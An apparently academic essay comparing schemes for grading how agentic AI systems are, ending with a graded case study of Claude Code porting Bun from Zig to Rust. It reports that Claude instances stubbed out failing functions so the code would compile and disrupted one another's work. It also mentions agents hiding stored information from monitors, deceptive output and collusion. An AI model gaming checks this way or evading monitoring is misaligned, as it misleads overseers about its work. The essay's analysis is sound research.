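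In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated environments, where an agent works through people, a more persuasive agent could earn a higher efficacy grade. The grade would reflect how much the agent's persuasion changed, regardless of how well the agent dealt with people.

In their review of earlier work, Chan and colleagues report that cognitive scientists and psychologists associate agency with intentions, plans, goals, communication and reasoning. Their own four characteristics include counterparts to goals and plans, but not to communication.

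### A count of 21 papers

Writing about agents in general still discusses interaction between agents, and Raji and Bashir's review of papers on governing agentic AI allows a rough count of how often. They searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and three other collections for work published from 2020 to 2025. The first search returned over 3,000 papers, which they narrowed to about 995 on AI governance. They then removed 552 about physical devices such as driverless cars and drones, 389 about other kinds of AI, and 33 that had not been peer-reviewed, which left 21 papers.

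Their table of attributes lists the papers that discuss each one, which gives these totals:

| Attribute of agentic AI | Papers out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 16 |
| Autonomy | 15 |
| Adaptability | 14 |
| Environmental interaction | 14 |
| Learning | 13 |
| Multi-agent systems | 9 |
| Workflow optimisation | 9 |
| Temporal coherence | 1 |

Raji and Bashir define the multi-agent attribute as the capability to hold a dialogue and coordinate with other agents and systems, which is close to social ability. Nine of the 21 papers discuss it, a sizeable minority but far fewer than discuss goal complexity or autonomy. Four papers, three of them about the law of principals and agents, do not appear under any attribute. Without those four, the share rises to just over half.

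The sample includes two of the schemes, Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper and Bent's, but neither is among the nine. It omits OpenAI's white paper and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's preprint. Most of the nine are surveys or general accounts of agentic AI. Writers who describe the technology may therefore be more likely to mention interaction than writers who grade it, though two schemes are too few to establish a pattern.

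The counts are also approximate. Raji and Bashir inferred some attributes that were not listed in the papers. For example, they say that a survey by Acharya and colleagues implies workflow optimisation without mentioning it, but they leave that survey out of the workflow row in their table.

### Whether language models made social ability redundant

Language models may have made social ability seem too common to be worth grading. In the 1990s, engineers expected agents to need a special language for exchanging requests. Agents built on language models can read and write ordinary messages, so a simple test of whether they can communicate would no longer distinguish them from each other. None of the authors gives this reason, and it does not fit every scheme, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade AlphaGo, which can play Go but cannot converse.

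The explanation also assumes that an agent that can write messages can work with other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives reasons to doubt this. It lists free-form text passed between agents as a risk factor, because neither agent can reliably tell what the other knows or needs. Another is that developers train language models to talk to a single user, so the models cannot reliably deal with several parties in the same context. The report cites Cemri and colleagues, who found that about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification.

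In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits where the contractor will travel from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing the free text with a form that has fields for the departure airport and cabin class. If a field were empty, the booking agent would stop and ask. Using such a form is a small step back towards the agent-communication languages of the 1990s.

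Agents that all write fluently may still differ in how well they work together, and a dimension for social ability could record that difference. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the agents themselves. Reid and colleagues quote GitHub's engineers, who blame failures to work together on "missing structure, not model capability".

### Grading one system at a time

All four schemes grade one system at a time, which helps explain why they leave out what happens among several agents. It does not explain why they leave out an agent's ability to interact with other agents, because the 1995 list also described individual agents and included social ability.

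Grading one system at a time also requires deciding what counts as one system. According to Reid and colleagues, commercial programming tools now create worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Messages among these workers are internal if a grader treats the whole tool as one system, but social ability matters again if each worker is a separate system. Grading the whole tool is more natural for a regulator or a customer, who deals with it as a whole, but it hides how the workers interact.

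### Interaction as a separate field of risk

There is better evidence that researchers came to treat interaction as a separate subject. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish the risks of individual agents from collective risks, such as coordination failures and harmful collusion, and cite Hammond and colleagues' work on multi-agent risks for the latter. Shavit and colleagues mention agents that communicate directly with one another in their white paper's discussion of indirect impacts, and warn that failures could spread between agents. Both groups regarded interaction as important, but neither counted it as part of what makes a system agentic. Neither group says this is why it left out a dimension for interaction, but their papers support this explanation best.

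By August 2026, failures involving several agents had their own framework. Reid and colleagues treat single-agent failures as background and analyse only those that involve at least two agents. They argue that these failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so an organisation has to govern the agents as a group. One example is false consensus, which testing each agent alone could miss. Agents built on the same model tend to share its blind spots, and developers train models to be agreeable, so several agents may confirm a mistake that an independent reviewer would have caught.

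They divide deployments into three tiers by the rules that bind the agents: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept shared rules, or there is no common authority. The tier can change while the agent stays the same. For example, if a shop's sales assistant normally talks to human customers and one customer sends an agent instead, the assistant's social ability has not changed, but the shop is now dealing with an agent it does not govern. A grade for social ability would not reflect this change, which is a good argument for studying interaction separately.

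However, a framework from 2026 cannot explain choices researchers made in 2023. This explanation fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel best, because by 2025 they could refer readers to existing work on multi-agent risks. Earlier researchers may have had few interacting products to grade. Even in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues talked to companies and found that they rarely designed agents to coordinate. Companies had several agents but seldom connected them, and in systems with several stages, often only one agent was active at a time.

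### Initiative and who sets the goals

Chan et al. and Shavit et al. explicitly assume that people set an agent's goals, but neither group says this is why they left out initiative. It is a plausible but incomplete reason, since an agent can take the initiative in pursuing someone else's goal.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for agents that set their own goals, but only at the highest level of goal complexity, where an agent can generate goals "in an unbounded way". They also write that more general agents can set themselves objectives across domains, but they do not include this in their levels of generality. An assistant that notices its user's passport is about to expire and offers to renew it without being asked shows everyday initiative, but this falls well short of generating unbounded goals, so it does not raise the assistant's level on the goal complexity scale.

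*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way to describe the middle ground. It says that every autonomous system has goals set by a designer or, metaphorically, by nature, but that an agent can also develop further goals from what it learns. A capuchin monkey's given goal is to find food. Once it learns from other monkeys that it can get food by cracking things open with a stone, finding a suitable stone presumably becomes a further goal.

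Raji and Bashir's table of attributes has no row for initiative, though people still mention it when they describe agents. Raji and Bashir themselves call agentic AI "proactive" and contrast it with generative AI, which waits for a prompt.

Researchers can also test what agents do without instructions. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which language-model agents had no external objective. The agents' behaviour was not random and differed by model, which suggests that a grade for initiative could separate systems. No agent tried to escape or persist beyond its session, and none asked for more capabilities. The sample is small. Because the researchers set up the cycles in which the agents ran, the experiment is better evidence about what agents choose to do once they are running than about whether they would start by themselves.

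### Grading disposition instead of ability

Initiative depends partly on what a system tends to do, whereas most of the newer dimensions grade what it can do. This may be another reason why it fits them badly. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, proposed a scheme that comes closer to grading tendencies. They object that benchmarks confuse agency with intelligence, because most of them measure how well agents reason, choose tools and complete tasks. To separate the two, they grade agency on three dimensions:

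- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and patterns of decision across tasks, regardless of what the immediate task requires.
- Independent operation is how far a system can proceed without continuous human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how far a system keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first approach fails.

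A very able system that gives up at the first error message could score lower on goal persistence than a weaker one that keeps trying other approaches. But the dimensions do not completely separate disposition from ability, because an agent has to be able to think of another strategy before it can switch to one, and it has to understand a request fairly well to make reasonable assumptions.

None of the three dimensions grades whether an agent starts something without being asked. Independent operation comes closest, but frequent requests for clarification count there as a sign of low agency. On the volition scale that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, a system gets credit for asking for clarification unprompted. An assistant that often asked its user questions could therefore score higher on volition and lower on independent operation.

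Boddy and Joseph want to measure these tendencies inside the model instead of judging them from its output, which a deceptive agent might manipulate. They would train probes, which are simple models that detect a property in the numbers a language model computes internally. For each dimension, a "reader" probe would estimate the current level and a "control" probe would supply a direction in which to change it. At a chosen layer of the model, the system would then make the adjustment

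*h* ← *h* + α*v*,

where *h* is the model's internal state at that layer, *v* is the direction for the dimension, and α is the strength of the change. A controller would adjust α until the reader's score reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might have low settings for rigidity and independence but a high one for persistence, to make it reliable.

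Boddy and Joseph took the method from Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Those attributes are easier to label than persistence. If an agent tries a tenth approach after nine have failed, one person might call it persistent and another might say it didn't recognise that the task was hopeless. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing. They suggest that, if it works, regulators could use it to limit agency in particular industries and insurers could use it to set premiums.

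### Timely response

The newer authors probably worried less about slow responses because many of the systems they discuss write, browse or program. This inference does not apply to self-driving cars, which have to react quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention real-time decision-making when they explain the high autonomy grade of Waymo's car, but their levels of autonomy do not include speed.

Speed now appears more often as a danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that graders might add speed of action to efficacy, in which case a faster agent could rate as more consequential and therefore riskier. Reid and colleagues list agents that act faster than people can review as a risk factor, and warn that a failure can spread through a group of agents before anyone can intervene. The older concern was whether an agent could keep up with its environment. A scheme could reasonably grade that as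 well as whether people can review the agent's actions in time, since a trading program might react too late to a falling price and still trade too fast for anyone to check.

### Control over internal state

Bent's temporal coherence grades how well an agent's memory lasts, but not who may change it. Control over such changes was part of autonomy in 1995, and its omission probably reflects a change of purpose. Control helped writers in the 1990s distinguish agents from programs that other software could run at will, whereas most of the newer authors want to keep people in control.

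OpenAI's white paper treats an agent's control over its own stored information as something to watch for. Shavit and colleagues list what a monitoring system should look for as an open question, and give the example of an agent that stores information somewhere on the internet so that it can retrieve it in a later session. Its user would wrongly assume that it had started the session without any earlier information. Boddy and Joseph's sliders would reverse the 1995 idea, because someone other than the agent would control part of its internal state.

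If an agent's control over its internal state is a hazard, that is a reason to grade it. An agent might also need more of this control in some cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how an agent can come to treat stored preferences as permission for more than the user intended. For example, over many interactions, it may come to treat a user's preference for fast checkout as permission to buy things without confirmation. Benchmarks generally reward agents for following stored preferences, and according to the survey, none gives credit to an agent that correctly declines to apply a preference it once held. To decline, an agent would need some control over its internal state, much as the 1995 definition required.

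### Mental vocabulary

The newer authors say explicitly that their schemes do not depend on human-like minds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that can navigate a room without having human-like beliefs about it.

The newer papers contain little about the strong notion's other requirement, which concerned how engineers design agents. In the 1990s, a programmer could build an agent with explicit representations of beliefs and obligations. Developers do not write a language model's beliefs into it one by one, so nobody can tell whether it has any by reading the code. This may be another reason mental vocabulary disappeared from the definitions, although it doesn't appear in any of the papers.

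Mental terms remain in common use. Reid and colleagues write about agents that plan, negotiate and collude. They use "plans" to mean that people would associate the agent's output with planning if a human had produced it. Boddy and Joseph come closer to the strong notion, because they look for preferences inside the model as well as in its behaviour. However, their dimensions cover attitudes that guide action but not attitudes that concern information, such as belief. Wooldridge and Jennings thought a description of an agent in mental terms needed both.

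## What the newer schemes added, and why

The newer schemes have no dimension for social ability, initiative or timely response. But they do grade difficulty (how difficult a system's goals and surroundings are), consequence (how much its actions affect) and breadth (how many kinds of task it can do), which the 1995 list did not include.

They also appear, at least in part, in a scheme from a May 2024 policy workshop. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from industry, academia, government and civil society. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*.

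| Scheme | Difficulty | Consequence | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning, in part | Directness of impact, but not its size | None |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity and environmental complexity | None | Part of goal complexity |
| Toner and colleagues | Goal complexity and environment complexity | Direct action | Part of goal complexity |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity | Efficacy | Generality |
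| Bent | Goal complexity | A requirement of the minimum test, but not graded | None |

Every scheme grades difficulty in some form. Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's has a separate dimension for each addition.

### From kind to amount

The 1995 list classifies programs by kind, usually based on how they work, such as whether they wait for instructions or can turn down a request. The additions measure how much a program can do and how much it can change, so they can separate programs of the same kind.

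A noughts-and-crosses program and a chess program that both choose moves by searching ahead could have the same design and meet the same properties from the 1995 list, but the chess program has a much more difficult goal. To illustrate consequence, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a medical system that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. Both might reason identically about the patient, but the second system's mistakes affect the patient directly. Breadth separates an assistant that can only book flights from one that can also draft contracts and test software, even if both take the same amount of initiative.

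### The 2024 workshop report

Toner and colleagues recommend against drawing a single line between agents and other systems. They describe four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- Goal complexity: it pursues complex, longer-term goals, or a variety of goals, instead of single tasks that someone has defined explicitly.
- Environment complexity: it works well in open-ended settings, where more states and actions are possible and it is harder to model what will happen next.
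- Independent planning and adaptation: it makes its own plan and changes it as needed, instead of following steps laid down in advance.
- Direct action: it acts in a real or virtual environment itself, instead of giving a person information or advice.

The scheme's examples are sequences of increasingly agentic systems. In cyber offence, the sequence starts with a chatbot that advises a human hacker, followed by a system that can win a staged hacking contest by itself, and then one that can plan and carry out a real intrusion. In business, it runs from a personal assistant to a factory manager to a "CEO-AI" that runs a whole company. In games, a system that plays StarCraft II ranks above one that plays several Atari games, which ranks above the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue scores lower partly because its designers gave it a database of openings and endgames, which reduced its need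 to adapt.

In the examples, the grade for direct action also reflects how much the action affects, which is not part of the definition. Under the definition, acting in a virtual environment counts as direct action, and both the system that wins the contest and the one that breaks into a real network act without a person in between. The contest winner still gets a lower grade because the contest is a constrained and simplified setting.

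The workshop report deals well with software that acts online. Such software does not fit neatly into Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's categories of simulated, mediated and physical environments. A program that manages a shop's stock might use only the internet, but it could still hire people or order goods for delivery. Toner and colleagues conclude that an agent does not need a robot body to affect the physical world directly.

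The report states the graded view separately, but two of its authors also worked on other schemes. Cullen O'Keefe had already co-written OpenAI's white paper, and Iason Gabriel later co-wrote the 2025 scheme. Toner and colleagues also say they drew on previous work. Their agreement with the other schemes is therefore weak evidence that these are the right dimensions.

The report by Toner and colleagues is better evidence of why people wanted a graded scheme. They wrote it for policymakers and warn that agents could cause more serious accidents, help scammers and cybercriminals, and make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. They say they want to point to a loose category of systems that companies are building, not to settle what agency is.

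### Oversight instead of construction

The change of purpose is probably the main reason for the additions. In the 1990s, Wooldridge's distinction between agents and objects helped programmers decide whether a component should be able to refuse a request. It would be less useful to an inspector, because the same control method might work in a household thermostat and a chemical plant, and the plant would need more frequent inspection.

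Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy because, they argue, rules that treat very different agents alike will create either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. They make a similar argument for efficacy, which they want regulators to use as a rough guide to risk. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. Staufer and colleagues say they selected elements of earlier definitions for the 2025 AI Agent Index that relate to a system's potential economic and scientific impact.

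The harms people expected also influenced the dimensions they chose. Chan and colleagues worried about systemic and delayed effects, often on people a system's designers had not considered, so long-term planning and directness of impact were natural things for them to grade.

If purpose explains the additions, a scheme for a different audience should have fewer of them. Bent's scheme fits this prediction. She offers her dimensions for research, benchmarking and system design, and contrasts her work with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's focus on governance. Her scheme grades difficulty but has no dimension for breadth or for the size of a system's effects.

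OpenAI's white paper fits this explanation less well, because it is about governance but has no dimension for consequence. Shavit and colleagues instead call agenticness an "impact multiplier", meaning that the effects of AI are likely to be larger, more frequent and sooner as systems become more agentic. They treat consequence as a result of agenticness, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a part of agenticness. Both papers are about oversight, which explains why they discuss consequences but not why they classify them differently. Interest in what a system may do was not entirely new either, since IBM's 1996 axes included the authority vested in an agent.

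### Why breadth began to vary

Most programs called agents in the 1990s did one job, such as filtering mail or rerouting electricity. Nearly all of them would have received the same low grade on a dimension for breadth.

Language models made it possible to build many different agents on the same model, because a model already had broad knowledge, could follow ordinary instructions and make plans, and could use email or a browser. Toner and colleagues describe how, in 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI added "scaffolding", software that turns a language model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. A user could ask such a system to write a presentation for a new company and send it to five investors. The early systems usually got stuck, but they suggested that a model able to produce text was closer to being able to act than people had assumed.

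Breadth now varies greatly between systems, and it is hard to predict how people will use the broadest ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that general-purpose agents may behave unexpectedly when used in unanticipated contexts. This is a good reason to grade breadth, but it does not explain why the schemes added difficulty or consequence.

### What a yes-or-no test lets in

Another reason for the change is that simple definitions of an agent are too broad. If a thermostat and a system that can run a company both count as agents, the word is of little use to a policymaker. Chan and colleagues avoided a yes-or-no definition because disciplines understand agency so differently that confusion and disagreement are common.

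The same problem explains why the schemes added new dimensions as well as degrees, because grading the old properties would not have solved it. A thermostat can work for years without intervention and responds promptly to every change in temperature, so it would score well on graded versions of autonomy and reactivity. To give it a low grade overall, a scheme has to account for how simple its task is, which a measure of difficulty does directly.

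Stricter requirements can also remedy the weakness of simple tests, without the use of degrees. Wooldridge kept thermostats out of the class of intelligent agents by requiring flexible action, and Bent excludes them by requiring planning over several steps. The weakness of simple tests is therefore a reason to consider difficulty, but it does not show that difficulty has to be graded.

### A coding system in 2026

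At the 2024 workshop, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, D.C., and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Two years later, people were giving agents much larger tasks.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best-documented cases. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. It has over 22 million downloads a month. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and recurring memory errors made it crash. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. He used Anthropic's Claude Code with a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5, and the work took 11 days in May 2026.

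Sumner ran about 50 looped workflows. In a typical loop, one instance of Claude did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances worked at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days. None of the code worked yet, and most of the remaining time went on making it compile and pass Bun's tests.

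Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the output, looked for problems and had Claude change the workflows to fix them.

Two of the problems bear on how to grade the system. Within minutes of the full run starting, instances began to disrupt one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that contained errors with stubs, which compile but do not do the function's work. Sumner then told the reviewing instances to reject elaborate excuses for workarounds. When every test passed on all six platforms, he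 tried the program himself and merged the new code. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product. The job was also unusually suitable for an agent, because it started with a more complete measure of success than most large projects do. The programmer Willison (2026) points out that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so they could check whether the new version behaved like the old one.

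### Four programs under five schemes

The table below compares this system with a thermostat, the 1990s mail-notification program *xbiff*, and a factory robot that welds car doors. The robot has no sensors to detect changes, and an engineer has programmed its every movement. "Claude Code" means the agent and its workflows on the Bun job, without Sumner. All the grades are judgements made for this comparison, not taken from the schemes' own publications.

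| Scheme | Dimension | Thermostat | *xbiff* | Factory robot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 list | Autonomy | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| 1995 list | Social ability | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 1995 list | Reactivity | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 1995 list | Pro-activeness | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
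| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Chan and colleagues | Goal-directedness | High | High | High | High |
| Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Shavit and colleagues | Environmental complexity | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Shavit and colleagues | Adaptability | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
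| Shavit and colleagues | Independent execution | High | High | High | Medium |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | A.1 | A.1 | A.1 | A.3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy | E.3 | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.1 | GC.2 | GC.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality | G.1 | G.1 | G.1 | G.3 |
| Bent | Minimum test | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

On the 1995 list, the three simpler systems meet half of the definition of autonomy, because they run without intervention but have no real control over what they do. They also meet half of the definition of pro-activeness, because each has a goal of sorts but never takes the initiative. None of them communicates in a language, since the icon that *xbiff* changes hardly counts as one. The thermostat and *xbiff* respond promptly to changes, but the robot would go through its movements even if the door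 were missing.

Claude Code meets the condition for autonomy because nobody directed each step and it chose how to repair errors, although Sumner changed its instructions between runs. Its instances passed written reviews to one another, which is enough for social ability, and they responded to failed tests. Initiative is the most doubtful grade because Sumner started the work and decided what to do next, although the instances worked out many steps for themselves.

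Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, all four systems have high goal-directedness, because each acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable result. The thermostat and the robot affect the world directly, whereas *xbiff* changes only an icon and relies on its user to act on the mail. Claude Code changed files directly, but its code reached the main version of Bun only when Sumner merged it. Claude Code rates medium on underspecification because the old code and the translation guide specified much of the work. It also rates medium on planning, because later repairs depended on earlier ones but Sumner decided the order of the main stages.

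The thermostat and *xbiff* get a low grade for Shavit and colleagues' goal complexity because any person could easily do what they do. The robot has only one goal, but it gets a medium grade because a person would find it hard to place accurate welds all day. Claude Code gets a high grade because its goal would have been very hard for a person. It also gets a high grade for environmental complexity because it had to use many tools over a long period. It adapted to thousands of unexpected errors, but its use of stubs shows that it did not always adapt well. The simpler systems do better than Claude Code on independent execution because they achieve their goals reliably with no supervision, while Claude Code needed an engineer's attention on most days.

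On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, each of the simpler systems has level 1 autonomy because it automates a single task. Claude Code fits their description of level 3, since it did most tasks alone and relied on a person for critical decisions. For goal complexity, the robot gets GC.2 because its goal requires a longer sequence of actions than the goals of the other two simple systems. Claude Code gets GC.4 because it had to balance many subgoals. Its generality grade reflects what it can do beyond the Bun job, since Staufer and colleagues' index includes it as an agent that can perform general-purpose tasks through code.

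The efficacy grades are less convincing. A thermostat gets E.3 for a minor effect on a physical environment, and Claude Code gets the same grade for a substantial and lasting effect through a human intermediary. The thermostat warms one room, while the port replaced the code of Bun, a program that other software depends on. Claude Code itself has run on the new version since June 2026. A grader could call the rewrite "comprehensive" and raise Claude Code to E.4, but that is still only one grade above the thermostat.

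Only Claude Code passes Bent's minimum test, because the other systems do not plan. The robot's failure is debatable, since Bent uses a robotic arm that picks up parts as an example of an agent at her threshold level. On her five dimensions, Claude Code seems to be at the intermediate level for everything except learning, where it is at the threshold level because improvements during the job came largely from changes to its instructions. Bent gives the same five grades to a personal assistant that manages a calendar and makes phone calls. Her scheme has only three levels and no measure of consequence, so it cannot distinguish that assistant from a system that rewrote half a million lines of code.

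### Where the rankings disagree

Dung's rule, which leaves two systems unranked if each leads on a different dimension, gives a way to compare the results without weights.

| Scheme | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1995 list | Claude Code first; the thermostat and *xbiff* equal second; the robot last |
| Chan and colleagues | The thermostat and the robot equal, and both above *xbiff*; Claude Code above *xbiff* but unranked against the other two |
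| Shavit and colleagues | The robot above the thermostat and *xbiff*, which are equal; Claude Code unranked against all three |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Claude Code, the robot, the thermostat, *xbiff* |
| Bent | Claude Code is the only agent |

The robot's rank changes the most. It is last on the 1995 list because it cannot react to a missing door. It comes second under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme because none of the grades depend on timely reaction, and the robot gets credit for handling physical objects and carrying out a longer sequence of actions.

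Claude Code does not come first under either of the 2023 schemes because both give credit for the absence of human involvement, and very simple devices need hardly any. This does not mean Claude Code is less able to work alone. If Sumner had asked it for a short script, it might have needed no supervision and earned a higher grade for independent execution. People tend to supervise an agent more closely when the job is difficult and a mistake would be serious, so a system can lose marks for independence because someone trusted it with harder work.

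Some of these rankings depend on debatable grades. A thermostat ordinarily does all of its work alone, so one could give it level 4 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale instead of level 1. It would then outrank Claude Code on autonomy, and the rule could no longer rank the two. A robot that had a camera and stopped when a door was missing would meet the 1995 definition of reactivity and match the thermostat.

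### Whether the additions measure capability instead

The main objection to the additions is that they measure how capable or powerful a system is, not how much of an agent it is. Toner and colleagues rank a CEO-AI above a personal assistant. But a human chief executive is more powerful than a clerk, and perhaps more skilled, without being more of an agent. Similarly, a model that had ported Bun in half the time would have been a better programmer, but not obviously more of an agent.

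The objection is even stronger for consequence, which depends partly on where people put a system. If someone connected the icon of the mail program *xbiff* to a factory alarm, the program could stop production with its code unchanged. Its efficacy would rise, but it would be no more agentic.

Boddy and Joseph's graded scheme leaves these additions out, since none of its three dimensions grades difficulty, breadth or consequence. They are also writing for regulators, and propose a general ceiling on agency to prevent harm to society as a whole. An interest in oversight therefore does not require defining agency partly by capability.

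One reply is that the name does not matter as long as the grades are useful. Someone deciding how closely to supervise a system needs to know what it can do and what it could damage, whether or not those things are part of agency. This is a good reason to collect the information, but not to include it in a definition of agency, since one could collect the same information and call it a risk profile. The 2025 AI Agent Index partly separates agency from risk, because its test of a product's influence is not part of its criteria for agency. However, one of those criteria is that a product can make substantial changes to its environment.

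A better reply is that some ability is part of what it means to pursue a goal. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon built a metal mouse that could find its way through an unfamiliar maze by trial and error and remember what it had learned. Suppose a second mouse followed a fixed series of turns that happened to lead to the exit of one maze. Both mice would get out of that maze, but if someone moved a wall, only Shannon's would look for another route. Its ability to cope with the change is the main reason to say it was trying to reach the exit. Russell and Norvig's dung beetle also fails to adjust when its circumstances change.

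This reply justifies grading adaptability and the difficulty of a system's environment, because varied and unpredictable conditions show whether the system is pursuing a goal or only repeating a routine. It also partly supports grading goal complexity, since a long task usually involves more obstacles. It does not justify treating breadth or consequence as part of agency. Shannon's mouse would have been no more goal-directed if it could also play chess or if reaching the exit had caused serious damage.

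The newer schemes do not always equate agency with skill. Chan and colleagues describe how a simple algorithm that predicts what users will like could change users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. They regard this as an increase in the algorithm's agency, although it has not improved at its intended task. Influencing people is arguably a skill too, but a test of prediction would not measure it.

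Keeping the grades separate avoids much of the harm the confusion could do. If a regulator combined them into one score, a developer who made a product more accurate might face stricter rules for having made it more "agentic", while a clumsy system that kept trying to get around its restrictions could score low and get little attention. With separate grades, the regulator could see that the first system is more capable, but would notice the second system's persistence only if the scheme graded it. Neither Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme nor the two from 2023 does.
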